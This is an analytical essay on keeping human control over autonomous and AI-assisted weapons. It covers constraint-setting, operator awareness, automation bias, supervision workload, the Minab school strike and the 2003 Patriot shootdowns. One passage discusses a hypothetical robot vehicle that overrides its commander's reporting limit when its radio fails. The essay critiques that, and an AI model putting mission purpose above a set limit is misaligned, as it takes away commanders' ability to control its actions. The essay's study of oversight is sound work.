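Wood argues that people can keep control of a weapon, and remain responsible for it, even if nobody can supervise or stop it after launch. Wood starts with weapons that armies already use. Nobody can recall an artillery shell or steer a fire-and-forget missile, and an anti-tank mine may explode long after the soldiers who laid it have left. If control required supervision up to the moment of impact, nobody would control any of these weapons.

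Wood argues that what matters is who sets the rules the weapon follows. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. People in the policy loop can choose the hardware, the area, the time and the description of the target. They can also require matching readings from several sensors before an attack, or switch off a vibration sensor over soft ground, where a tank causes little vibration. Each choice removes some possible outcomes. If they understand the weapon well enough to foresee the remaining outcomes, the weapon extends their will, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at the temperature somebody chose. If the room is then too cold for a visitor who is ill, the person who set the thermostat and forgot about the visitor is at fault.

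Wood's argument holds only if states act in good faith, the people who deploy the weapon are competent, and the weapon does not learn in the field. Wood does not argue that such weapons should be used, since other legal or moral objections may still rule them out.

The weak point in Wood's argument is that it uses "control" in two senses. Wood holds that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. In that sense almost any launch is under control, so we know whom to blame but not whether the launch was reasonable. Elsewhere Wood also requires that users can reasonably foresee what the weapon will do. This second sense is the one that matters for the people near the target, and it depends on what the constraint-setters know.

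Hughes doubts that constraint-setters can know enough if the weapon recognises its targets by deep learning, the method the search aircraft's detector uses. He argues that such programs cannot understand context and that people can hardly ever work out how they reach a result, so a program may appear to work as intended when it does not. This makes it harder for operators, commanders and weapon reviewers to fulfil their legal duties. He grants that the programs could comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances, but concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use them to recognise targets unless the programs can be made explainable and able to understand context.

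Wood's anti-tank weapon partly avoids this objection because people can explain its mistakes. A bulldozer is heavy and loud, so anyone who knows what the sensors measure can guess that the weapon will mistake it for a tank. The search aircraft's planner knows about the problem with tractors only if somebody happened to test them. Wood's comparison with a grenade thrown into a building has the same limitation, because the soldier who throws it does not know who is inside but knows roughly how far the fragments fly.

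Even so, Hughes's condition looks too strict for some missions. If reconnaissance shows that a stretch of desert or open sea contains no civilians, and a cordon keeps them out, a detector whose decisions nobody can explain cannot kill any civilians there, however strange its mistakes. Tight limits can then substitute for an explanation, but they cannot fully substitute for context, because a tank crew can surrender even in an empty desert. Wood's position is therefore most convincing for short attacks on military equipment in places without civilians, and least convincing for attacks on people or over farmland.

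Boulanin and colleagues start from the opposite position but reach a similar conclusion. They insist that decisions made during development or general planning cannot replace controls on the specific attack. But they accept that, in some narrow circumstances, a weapon aimed at objects might not need supervision if its limits and surroundings make the user sufficiently certain that it will not endanger protected people.

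### Giving a robot mission orders

The approaches so far specify what a robot must not do. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that commanders treat capable robots more like subordinates. Many Western armies practise *mission command*, in which a commander explains a mission's purpose, desired result and acceptable risk, then lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. A robot under such orders could adapt when the plan fails or the radio link drops. The paper argues that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous machines and gives the enemy a radio link to attack.

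Its main example is a fictional case in which a soldier is badly wounded and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one and tells it to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

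Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate. In this story it was clearly the right choice, because waiting could have killed the patient and the detour put nobody else in much danger. But the 5 per cent limit held only while the radio worked. The commander had not said what the vehicle should do if it could not report, and it gave the purpose of the mission priority over the limit.

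The same habit would be dangerous in the search aircraft. Suppose its orders are to stop an armoured column from reaching a bridge, and to ask before it attacks anything outside area K. The link fails, and a vehicle that looks armoured drives out of the area towards the bridge. If the aircraft puts the purpose before the limit, it will attack, although the infantry company is waiting just across the boundary; otherwise it will let the vehicle go, and the column may reach the bridge. A good lieutenant might know which limits the commander would never want broken. The paper concedes that mutual trust between commander and machine is impossible and proposes relying on confidence within tested bounds instead. It also rates robots' ability to follow a commander's intent and use initiative more highly than it did at first, partly because of a story it invented, which is weak evidence that a real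 machine could do so.

Commanders can use mission orders and fixed limits together. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, who, as Hepworth and colleagues explain, used it to mean something closer to Wood's approach. Her model was the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. An "advance control directive" would likewise set out well-bounded actions that a weapon may take in various situations. A commander could combine the two ideas by letting the robot choose its route, speed and search pattern, but setting the boundary, the target type and the need for approval as limits that no purpose can override. The order must also state what the robot should do if it gets no reply. For a detour with a wounded soldier on board, no reply could mean "carry on", but for a strike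 outside the area it should mean "do not fire".

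## What must operators and commanders know before and during use?

The commander and the operator have to judge during use whether the limits still suit the situation, however carefully people set them. They need different knowledge because they make different decisions.

### Before activation

The commander has to compare using the aircraft with alternatives such as sending a patrol or waiting a day. That takes knowledge the operator may not have, including how much it matters to stop the tanks and how much risk of error that could justify. The operator needs more detailed knowledge of the day's conditions and of the machine, including its software version and mode. Neither can redo the work of the people who chose the targets, but an operator can still ask when somebody last looked at the location. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, points out that discussion of drone warfare in Afghanistan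 often focused on the pilots, although other people designated the targets, in a process that may involve hundreds of people over months.

Operators and commanders should both ask whether the day's situation lies inside the operating envelope. Suppose the ground is dry and the light is good on the morning of a mission, but combines are out in the fields, and the testers never tried the aircraft around them. An operator who knows the weather limits but not this gap in the testing would start the aircraft without first calling the commander.

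They should also know what the aircraft will probably do. Over the original area it produces 19.5 flags on average, about half of them wrong. If it carries two weapons and attacks the first two vehicles it flags, it will on average hit one armoured vehicle and one vehicle that isn't. A flag comes about every two minutes, so it will use both weapons roughly four minutes into the mission. A commander who knows this should refuse attack mode there, even without considering rare malfunctions.

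The worst plausible outcome needs separate thought. If four such aircraft fly over four similar areas, they could make eight wrong strikes in total. The aircraft share one detector, so they may all mistake the same model of tractor for a tank. Treating their errors as independent gives a chance of about one in 200 for eight wrong strikes, which may therefore be too low.

The worst outcome can also include harm to people on the operator's own side. According to Schraagen, the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which defend ships against incoming missiles, engage anything that matches the speeds and angles of approach operators have set, including friendly targets. Before switching on the gun, a crew therefore has to know which friendly aircraft might match those settings.

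### Keeping track of the mission

While the aircraft flies, the operator needs *situational awareness*. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes three levels of it, following the researcher Mica Endsley. At the first level, the operator notices the relevant facts, such as a new flag near the eastern boundary. At the second, the operator understands what they mean, for instance that a vehicle going back and forth in straight lines is probably harvesting. An operator can reach the first level without the second, by noticing every flag but not realising that all the flagged vehicles are tractors. At the third, the operator foresees what will happen next, for instance that the aircraft will fire in a few seconds unless somebody stops it.

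Operators find it hard to maintain such awareness when they supervise a machine that seldom needs help. Puscas, who wrote the UNIDIR study, considers it unreasonable to expect constant vigilance from someone in a passive role. One expert told her that command centres are often quiet until something suddenly happens, and that people then struggle to make sense of it however good the interface is. Britain's Ministry of Defence has suggested having operators search for defined objects or explore anomalies. The search aircraft's operator could mark every piece of farm machinery in view, which would give them something useful to do and show whether the planner was right about the traffic.

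Operators also have to recognise signs that the aircraft has left its operating envelope, such as snowfall, a jump in the reported position, or repeated circling over one spot. The number of flags is a useful sign because the operator can know beforehand how many to expect. At 19.5 flags per mission, about five should appear in the first ten minutes. If flags arrived independently, chance would produce 12 or more in that time on about one mission in 220, and none on about one in 130. Either result is a good reason to stop and find out why. A normal count is only weak evidence that the aircraft is working properly, since it may be flagging tractors and missing tanks.

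The operator must know how long an abort takes. If the aircraft in attack mode fires 15 seconds after it flags a vehicle, and the abort command takes two seconds to arrive, an operator who spends 20 seconds checking the picture will abort too late. Aborting first and checking afterwards is safer, but it will sometimes let a tank escape, and operators will hesitate unless the commander has told them beforehand that this is acceptable. Operators also need to know which way the aircraft will fly home after an abort.

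Even a short loss of control can be dangerous. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone was out of human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. The Coast Guard had to rescue the captain.

### Relying on the machine too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An operator may approve a strike on a vehicle that is plainly towing hay because the screen labels it "armoured vehicle". The bias can also lead people to stop looking for problems because the machine has not raised an alarm.

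In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter and shot it down. Puscas blames a poorly designed display, which made the crew think the airliner was descending towards them. She also blames their overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, which kept them from challenging its identification.

More reliable automation can make this problem worse, because its supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and take over when it fails. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. In the search aircraft example, an operator covering the smaller area, with only 50 other vehicles, can approve every flag without looking and be right 19 times out of 20, so the operator learns from experience that looking is a waste of time. Because the planner's choice of this area removes most of the false flags, the operator also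 gets far less practice in spotting them.

*Disuse*, the opposite error, is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. Near the end of a successful day, about nine flags in ten are wrong, and an operator who has just rejected nine tractors may well reject the last tank too.

Stepping in can also be risky. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites a comparison of search-and-rescue teams with and without human operators. Operators helped when they redirected robots to cover the ground better or get through difficult terrain, but some of their other interventions were unnecessary or harmful.

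Operators should aim for *calibrated reliance*, which means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Matching trust to the system's average performance is not enough. An operator who knows that half the flags are right, and so approves half of them at random, will approve about five of the ten false flags and reject nearly five of the tanks. To do better, the operator has to know which flags to doubt, such as those near decoys or on tractors with front loaders. A tester's list of known failures is therefore more useful to an operator than an accuracy figure.

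### What the screen must show

An operator far from the aircraft knows only what the interface shows. Puscas names three properties an interface should support. *Observability* means the operator can see the machine's state, including its mode, position and link quality. *Predictability* means the operator can tell how it will behave, for example which vehicle it will attack and in how many seconds. *Directability* means the operator can change what it does. If there is an abort button, the interface should also confirm that the aircraft has received the command, because otherwise the operator may look away too soon.

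American policy requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but Puscas warns that people can mistake this for a demand for simplicity. Many experts on such systems believe that a tidy screen only hides complexity from its users. For example, a green light labelled "inside envelope" would be easy to read, but if the software behind it checks only the height, light level and weather, it will stay green during a harvest. It would be better to list the conditions the software has checked and those it cannot check.

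The operator also needs evidence that doesn't come from the detector. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", letting the machine steer while they looked where they needed to. The operator of the search aircraft should be able to see the original picture as well as the label, and to turn the camera back for a second look.

Adding aircraft makes a good display harder to design. *FleetScape* (2026) notes that many existing interfaces spread the information over separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. The operator has to fit these together mentally and rotate each view to match the drone's heading, which means keeping track of four headings when there are four aircraft. Explanations of the AI's reasoning can help, but Puscas cautions that they also add complexity, which can weaken human control. Few operators will have time to read an explanation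 if the aircraft fires after 15 seconds.

The interface could also monitor the operator. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes software that used eye movements and behaviour to classify an operator's situational awareness as high or low. It was right 74 per cent of the time in a simulated task with two robots. That might be accurate enough to prompt a tired operator to take a break, but not to certify that somebody is alert enough to approve strikes.

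### Can one person check every flag?

Suppose one operator supervises four search aircraft in report mode, each over an area like the original one. At 19.5 flags each, the operator receives 78 flags in 2,400 seconds, or one about every 31 seconds, and about 40 of them are false. If there are N aircraft, each produces F flags in T seconds, and each check takes c seconds, then checking takes up this share of the operator's time:

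N × F × c / T

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses a similar formula to estimate how busy one person would be while helping ten robots that are learning manual tasks. The estimates range from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent across tasks, but the paper notes that such averages put no limit on waiting times or on how many robots need help at once. The table therefore includes the average wait before a check begins.

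| Time per check | Share of the operator's time | Average wait | Flags beyond the operator's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33% | 2 seconds | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 65% | 19 seconds | 0 |
| 30 seconds | 98% | About 2 minutes | 0 |
| 40 seconds | 130% | Grows until the end | 18 |
| 60 seconds | 195% | Grows until the end | 38 |

The waiting times assume that flags arrive at random, independently of one another. Real flags tend to cluster, for instance when an aircraft reaches a farmyard, so real waits would probably be longer.

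A trained supervisor therefore has time to glance at every flag, but probably not to verify each one carefully. In ten seconds, an operator can see that a vehicle is a bus. It probably takes closer to a minute to compare its position with the no-strike list and with friendly units, and to watch whether it moves like a tank. At that rate, the flags from four aircraft would take 78 minutes to check in a 40-minute mission. Training may speed up the checks, but it would have to halve the time just for the operator to keep up.

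Operators can still make bad decisions when they have enough time. An operator who rejects 90 per cent of the 40 false flags still lets four through.

*Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can manage. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time each interaction takes. One search aircraft produces a flag about every 123 seconds, so if each check takes a minute, the fan-out is about two. But two aircraft would leave the operator almost no spare time, and flags cluster, so one aircraft per operator seems more sensible. In the smaller area, each aircraft produces only about ten flags, and the same operator could supervise three with a quarter of the time free.

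### How many robots have people supervised?

According to *GURU* (2026), American civil rules require a waiver for one person to control more than one small drone at a time. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described having at least one operator per uncrewed aircraft as normal military practice.

DARPA field exercises suggest that one person can supervise many more robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a "swarm commander" in charge of a mixed swarm of ground and air robots at US Army urban training sites. The commander completed the missions, but the estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold. IEEE Spectrum reported later results from the same research, in which commanders were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time during a particularly hard exercise lasting several days. Both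 findings could be true if the overloads were frequent but very short.

These commanders did not check each robot's decisions. Adams told Oregon State University that they selected a "play" and made minor adjustments to it, like a quarterback. They also had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in the same DARPA programme that divided the human work among five roles, including a commander who set objectives, a swarm operator and an engineer who looked after the robots' condition.

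The number of aircraft may have little effect on an operator's workload if they rarely need a decision. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), pilots supervised delivery drones in 60-minute trials, some with bad weather or crewed aircraft nearby. The number of drones did not significantly affect the pilots' overall workload, which generally stayed normal.

Sudden changes in the number of drones can be harder to handle. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Small changes in number between clips had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight drones at once lowered it. The viewers were online volunteers and the task was artificial, so the exact figures do not transfer to a control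 station. Still, if an operator's station fails, a commander should be careful about handing that operator's four aircraft to a colleague who is already supervising four.

Hunt and colleagues think it is impractical to define one swarm size that people can manage, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour. These experiments show that one person can direct 100 robots. None of them measured how often a supervisor catches a wrong target among dozens of right ones, so they do not support letting one person approve all the robots' targets.

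### When the AI acts first

The American targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor. This could change what happens when an operator runs out of time. According to NDTV, the revised doctrine is unclassified but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public edition dates from 2018.

Suppose each check takes 40 seconds, so the operator of four aircraft never reaches 18 of the 78 flags. If the aircraft need approval to attack, those 18 flags lapse and the aircraft miss some tanks. If the aircraft act on their own while the same operator monitors them on the same screen, they attack the 18 vehicles without a check for as long as they have weapons, and about half of those vehicles are not armoured.

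Operators who monitor a robot need to know what it is about to do, how many seconds remain before it acts, and whether it has identified the target correctly. They also need authority to stop an attack before they can prove it is wrong.

The doctrine tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area. But they can exercise that responsibility only by limiting how many actions the AI may start while one person is watching, and the published account mentions no such limit.

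### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported at least 168 dead. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. The investigators concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond simple negligence, Reuters reported in *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

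The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October and appears not to have done so since. The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, whom Bloomberg interviewed for an article that the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. That entry went into Maven, software made by Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff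 prepare lists of targets. The site was recommended as a target for the first day.

The officials said that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the mistake, but cuts had reduced Central Command's team of them from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

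People dispute how much of the blame belongs to the AI. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the analysts who kept the target lists. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

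These accounts are fairly consistent. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, and nothing published so far shows that software invented the target or decided to attack it. But if reviewers skipped a check because they believed Maven had done it, that is the silent form of automation bias. It is unclear how many reviewers believed this, or whether any would otherwise have looked more closely. The evidence is second-hand, and some sources may want to shift the blame.

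A Tomahawk flies to the location its users choose, so closer supervision of the missile in flight would probably not have revealed the mistake. Adding human reviewers did not help much either. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, confidence in the site's military status stayed high as the target passed from one reviewer to the next. The reviewers all relied on the same wrong entry, so their agreement was not independent confirmation that the site was military.

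Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and these have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. This is a sensible fix, but it gives staff more reason to expect the software to find stale entries, so they now need to know how many it misses.

### Can people verify targets at this speed?

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm, and said that AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Another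 witness, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, warned that this speed makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

The witnesses presented arguments rather than measurements, but the Iran campaign gives some idea of the workload. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff reportedly had only days to assess and approve them. If they had three days and worked round the clock, a single review team would have had a little over four minutes per target, and ten teams would have had about 43 minutes per target. People can therefore verify targets at high volume if there are enough reviewers. But the Pentagon was cutting its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent while its software let it propose targets faster.

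Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told senators that humans make the decisions and that AI does not make lethal ones. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) explains that the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. Hegseth's statement may be accurate, but Mysyshyn's question would still be open, because a human can make a decision without having time to check it.

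Speed also matters more against some targets than others. Tanks seen half an hour ago may now be ten kilometres away, so a commander who waits for another check may lose them. The compound in Minab had been in the same place for years, but its reviewers were short of time because the administration chose to open the campaign with an overwhelming first day. Before they accept a shorter check, commanders should ask whether the hurry comes from the enemy or from their own timetable.

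Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to look beyond how autonomous a system is and ask how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Whether an audit is possible depends largely on what operators and commanders record.

### After the mission

When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Hehir. Without records of AI use, nobody can tell whether a system needs repair or its users need different instructions.

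Besides the software version and the conditions, the search aircraft's log should show what the operator saw for each flag, what they decided and how many seconds they took. These times can reveal automation bias. If an operator spends 20 seconds on each flag at the start of a shift but four seconds at the end, and has stopped rejecting any, they are probably no longer checking the flags properly. Operators should also record why they rejected a flag, because testers can use each rejected tractor as an example.

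Before the launch, the commander should write down why the aircraft is the right choice and what result to expect. Without that record, people will be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever happened was what they expected. After the strike, somebody has to find out what the weapons hit.

These records help the next mission only if someone reads them in time. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the Minab strike. If other entries in the targeting database are as old as the school's, staff may keep using them until that review is complete.

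## How does knowledge pass between the roles, and who answers when it does not?

An operator's note about a rejected tractor is useful only if it reaches somebody who can change the detector, the limits or the training. Operators also need to hear about the weaknesses testers found, since they may meet them on a mission. Information going either way passes through several offices, and people in each one rewrite it for their own purposes.

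### From the test report to the operator and back

For the search aircraft, the handovers might look like this:

| From and to | Document | Who writes it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to testers | Model documentation: training data, intended use, known errors | The manufacturer's engineers | The company keeps its data secret |
| Testers to constraint-setters | Test report with the operating envelope | The test team | Classification keeps it from people who need it |
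| Constraint-setters to units | Weapon review, rules of engagement, procedures | Lawyers, staff officers, planners | A limit loses part of its meaning |
| Units to operators | Lessons, checklists, shift briefings | Instructors and outgoing crews | The people who knew have left |
| Engineers to everyone | Version record: what changed, which tests they repeated | The engineers who made the update | The update arrives before the record |
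| Operators to testers | Mission logs, after-action reports | Operators and commanders | Nobody has to act on them |

A limit can lose its meaning even if everyone is careful. Suppose testers report that they never tried the detector among farm machinery. The lawyer who reviews the weapon forbids attack mode where farm machinery is working. Staff officers want a rule that planners can check, so they write "not during the harvest". A planner sees that the harvest is two weeks away and approves a search over farmland. The instructor leaves the harvest to the planners and teaches operators about snow and decoys. Each version reasonably shortens the one before, but the operator never learns that a tractor might fool the detector, and a farmer may drive one at any time of year.

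The risk of losing a warning grows with each handover. If each of four handovers independently has a 90 per cent chance of preserving a warning, it reaches the operator about 66 per cent of the time (0.9^4). If the testers also brief the operators directly, and this independently works 90 per cent of the time, the warning is lost only when both routes fail, about 3 per cent of the time (0.34 × 0.1). An hour with someone who ran the trials may therefore help an operator more than a better manual would.

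Manufacturers may have commercial reasons to withhold training data and known errors, in which case testers must rediscover by trial what the engineers already know. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats brittleness and opacity as design problems rather than operator problems, and argues that it is largely too late to change how well people can oversee a system once it is in the field. The paper proposes certifying systems before the government awards a contract. This timing makes sense because a buyer who has not yet signed can still insist on seeing the manufacturer's records. However, a certificate for one version of a detector is little evidence of how the next version will perform.

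Military secrecy is easier to justify, because a list of objects that fool the detector would be very useful to an enemy. The test team can partly get round this secrecy by giving a unit the instruction, such as "keep away from farm machinery", without the error rates behind it. But an operator who does not know the reason for the rule will find it hard to extend it to a bulldozer.

Knowledge can also be lost at a change of shift. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. Ships and aircraft use *Identification Friend or Foe* (IFF) to help tell friends from enemies. It sends a radio signal to an aircraft, and equipment on board replies automatically with the aircraft's identity. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that faults in the IFF had gone essentially unaddressed for weeks. The Washington Times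 (2025) reported that a new shift took over in the ship's combat centre while the jets were returning to their carrier, and that the new operators did not know about the malfunction. The outgoing shift could easily have told them, though this might not have saved the jet, since Task & Purpose reported that poor training and other faulty equipment also contributed.

Updates can introduce faults. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, described a Patriot flight test in which both interceptors missed because of an error in a new process for updating the missiles' software. Even a good update is a problem for an operator who trained on the previous version and has not heard about the change. Engineers could program the search aircraft to lock attack mode until its operator has been briefed on the installed version. This would occasionally leave a unit without an aircraft it badly needed,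 so a commander would need to be able to override the lock and would have to record why.

### What the Army knew about Patriot

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. People wrote its criteria for classifying targets, so its behaviour should have been easier to explain to crews than a learned detector's.

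John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the logic of its automatic mode came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are far more likely. Early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the mode.

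In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast for people to control each step. After the war, the Army was very pleased with Patriot, and the caution faded. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

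Testers had also found the weakness. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley reports that a series of operational tests showed Patriot misclassifying some of the objects it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the finding never entered operator training, tactics or units' standing procedures. The Army assumed that operators would make up for these errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

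Crews learned from the prevailing culture to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, which was close to the opposite of what the testers had found. Their training consisted largely of routine drills, and they came to believe that they were ready for combat because they performed the drills well. The Army's own inquiry later called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

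### The two shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado descending to its base for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault that its crew did not know about, so it did not answer the battery's query. The Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay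 through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of what else was in the air. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It estimated that they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters for judging them because a crew taught to expect false alarms could have watched the track a little longer if they had a minute, but would barely have had time to read the display in ten seconds.

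After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley thinks the director either did not know what the order would now do or forgot it under pressure. The standby rule had changed the effect of a familiar order, and the people using it had apparently had little or no practice with the change.

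### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success because crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It identified three shortfalls behind the shootdowns. The IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, crews ran Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust its software. Running it this way would suit a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign.

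Trust was a poor rule because, as with tractors in the search area, the base rate of real targets was low. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights is only about one in 20,000, but American crews made just 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. A crew who knew how rare real targets were would have had good reason to doubt a missile symbol.

The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agreed, but put more weight on expertise. In his view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the policy on human control. He concluded that crews must accept that the system makes mistakes, learn from experience when it deserves trust, and practise on difficult cases instead of routine drills. He also wanted developers to try out designs with users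 while they could still change them. But he doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment.

Hawley had warned the Army for years, so he had a personal stake in showing that the shootdowns were predictable. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry, which had no such stake, also criticised the habit of trusting the system. They also found faults that better-trained Patriot crews could not have repaired, such as the Tornado's silent IFF. The evidence therefore supports the claim that training contributed to the shootdowns, but not that better training alone would have prevented both.

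### Findings that nobody has to answer

The Army later wrote new Patriot software to correct many of the problems from the war, and Hawley's team helped evaluate it in a 2006 test. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and during the test they still engaged friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley's team argued that these problems were serious, but the problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

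Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. When testers find a fault in the equipment, the programme manager has to produce a plan for fixing it as a condition of release, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors progress. When they find a fault in the training, the evaluator can tell the commands that run it, but it judged that it had no authority to make them respond. Earlier reviewers had often labelled human errors "training issues" to be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

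By 2017 the Army had added checks on engagement decisions and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

For the search aircraft, a named person should therefore be responsible for each incident report. If an operator reports that the detector marks haystacks as tanks, that person should have to change the detector, the limits or the lesson by a set date, or explain in writing why no change is needed. The report must also reach the system that others actually use, unlike the analyst's note about the school in Minab.

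### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a way for people to rely less on these documents. A soldier who handles a combat dog works with it throughout its training, decides when to let it off the lead, and stays with it after the mission. Wood would give the operators of opaque AI systems a similar role. They would attend the system's training, learn what data it uses, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it. In the field, they would judge whether it was lawful and safe to use, and would have to halt a strike if it was not. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have some say in any retraining.

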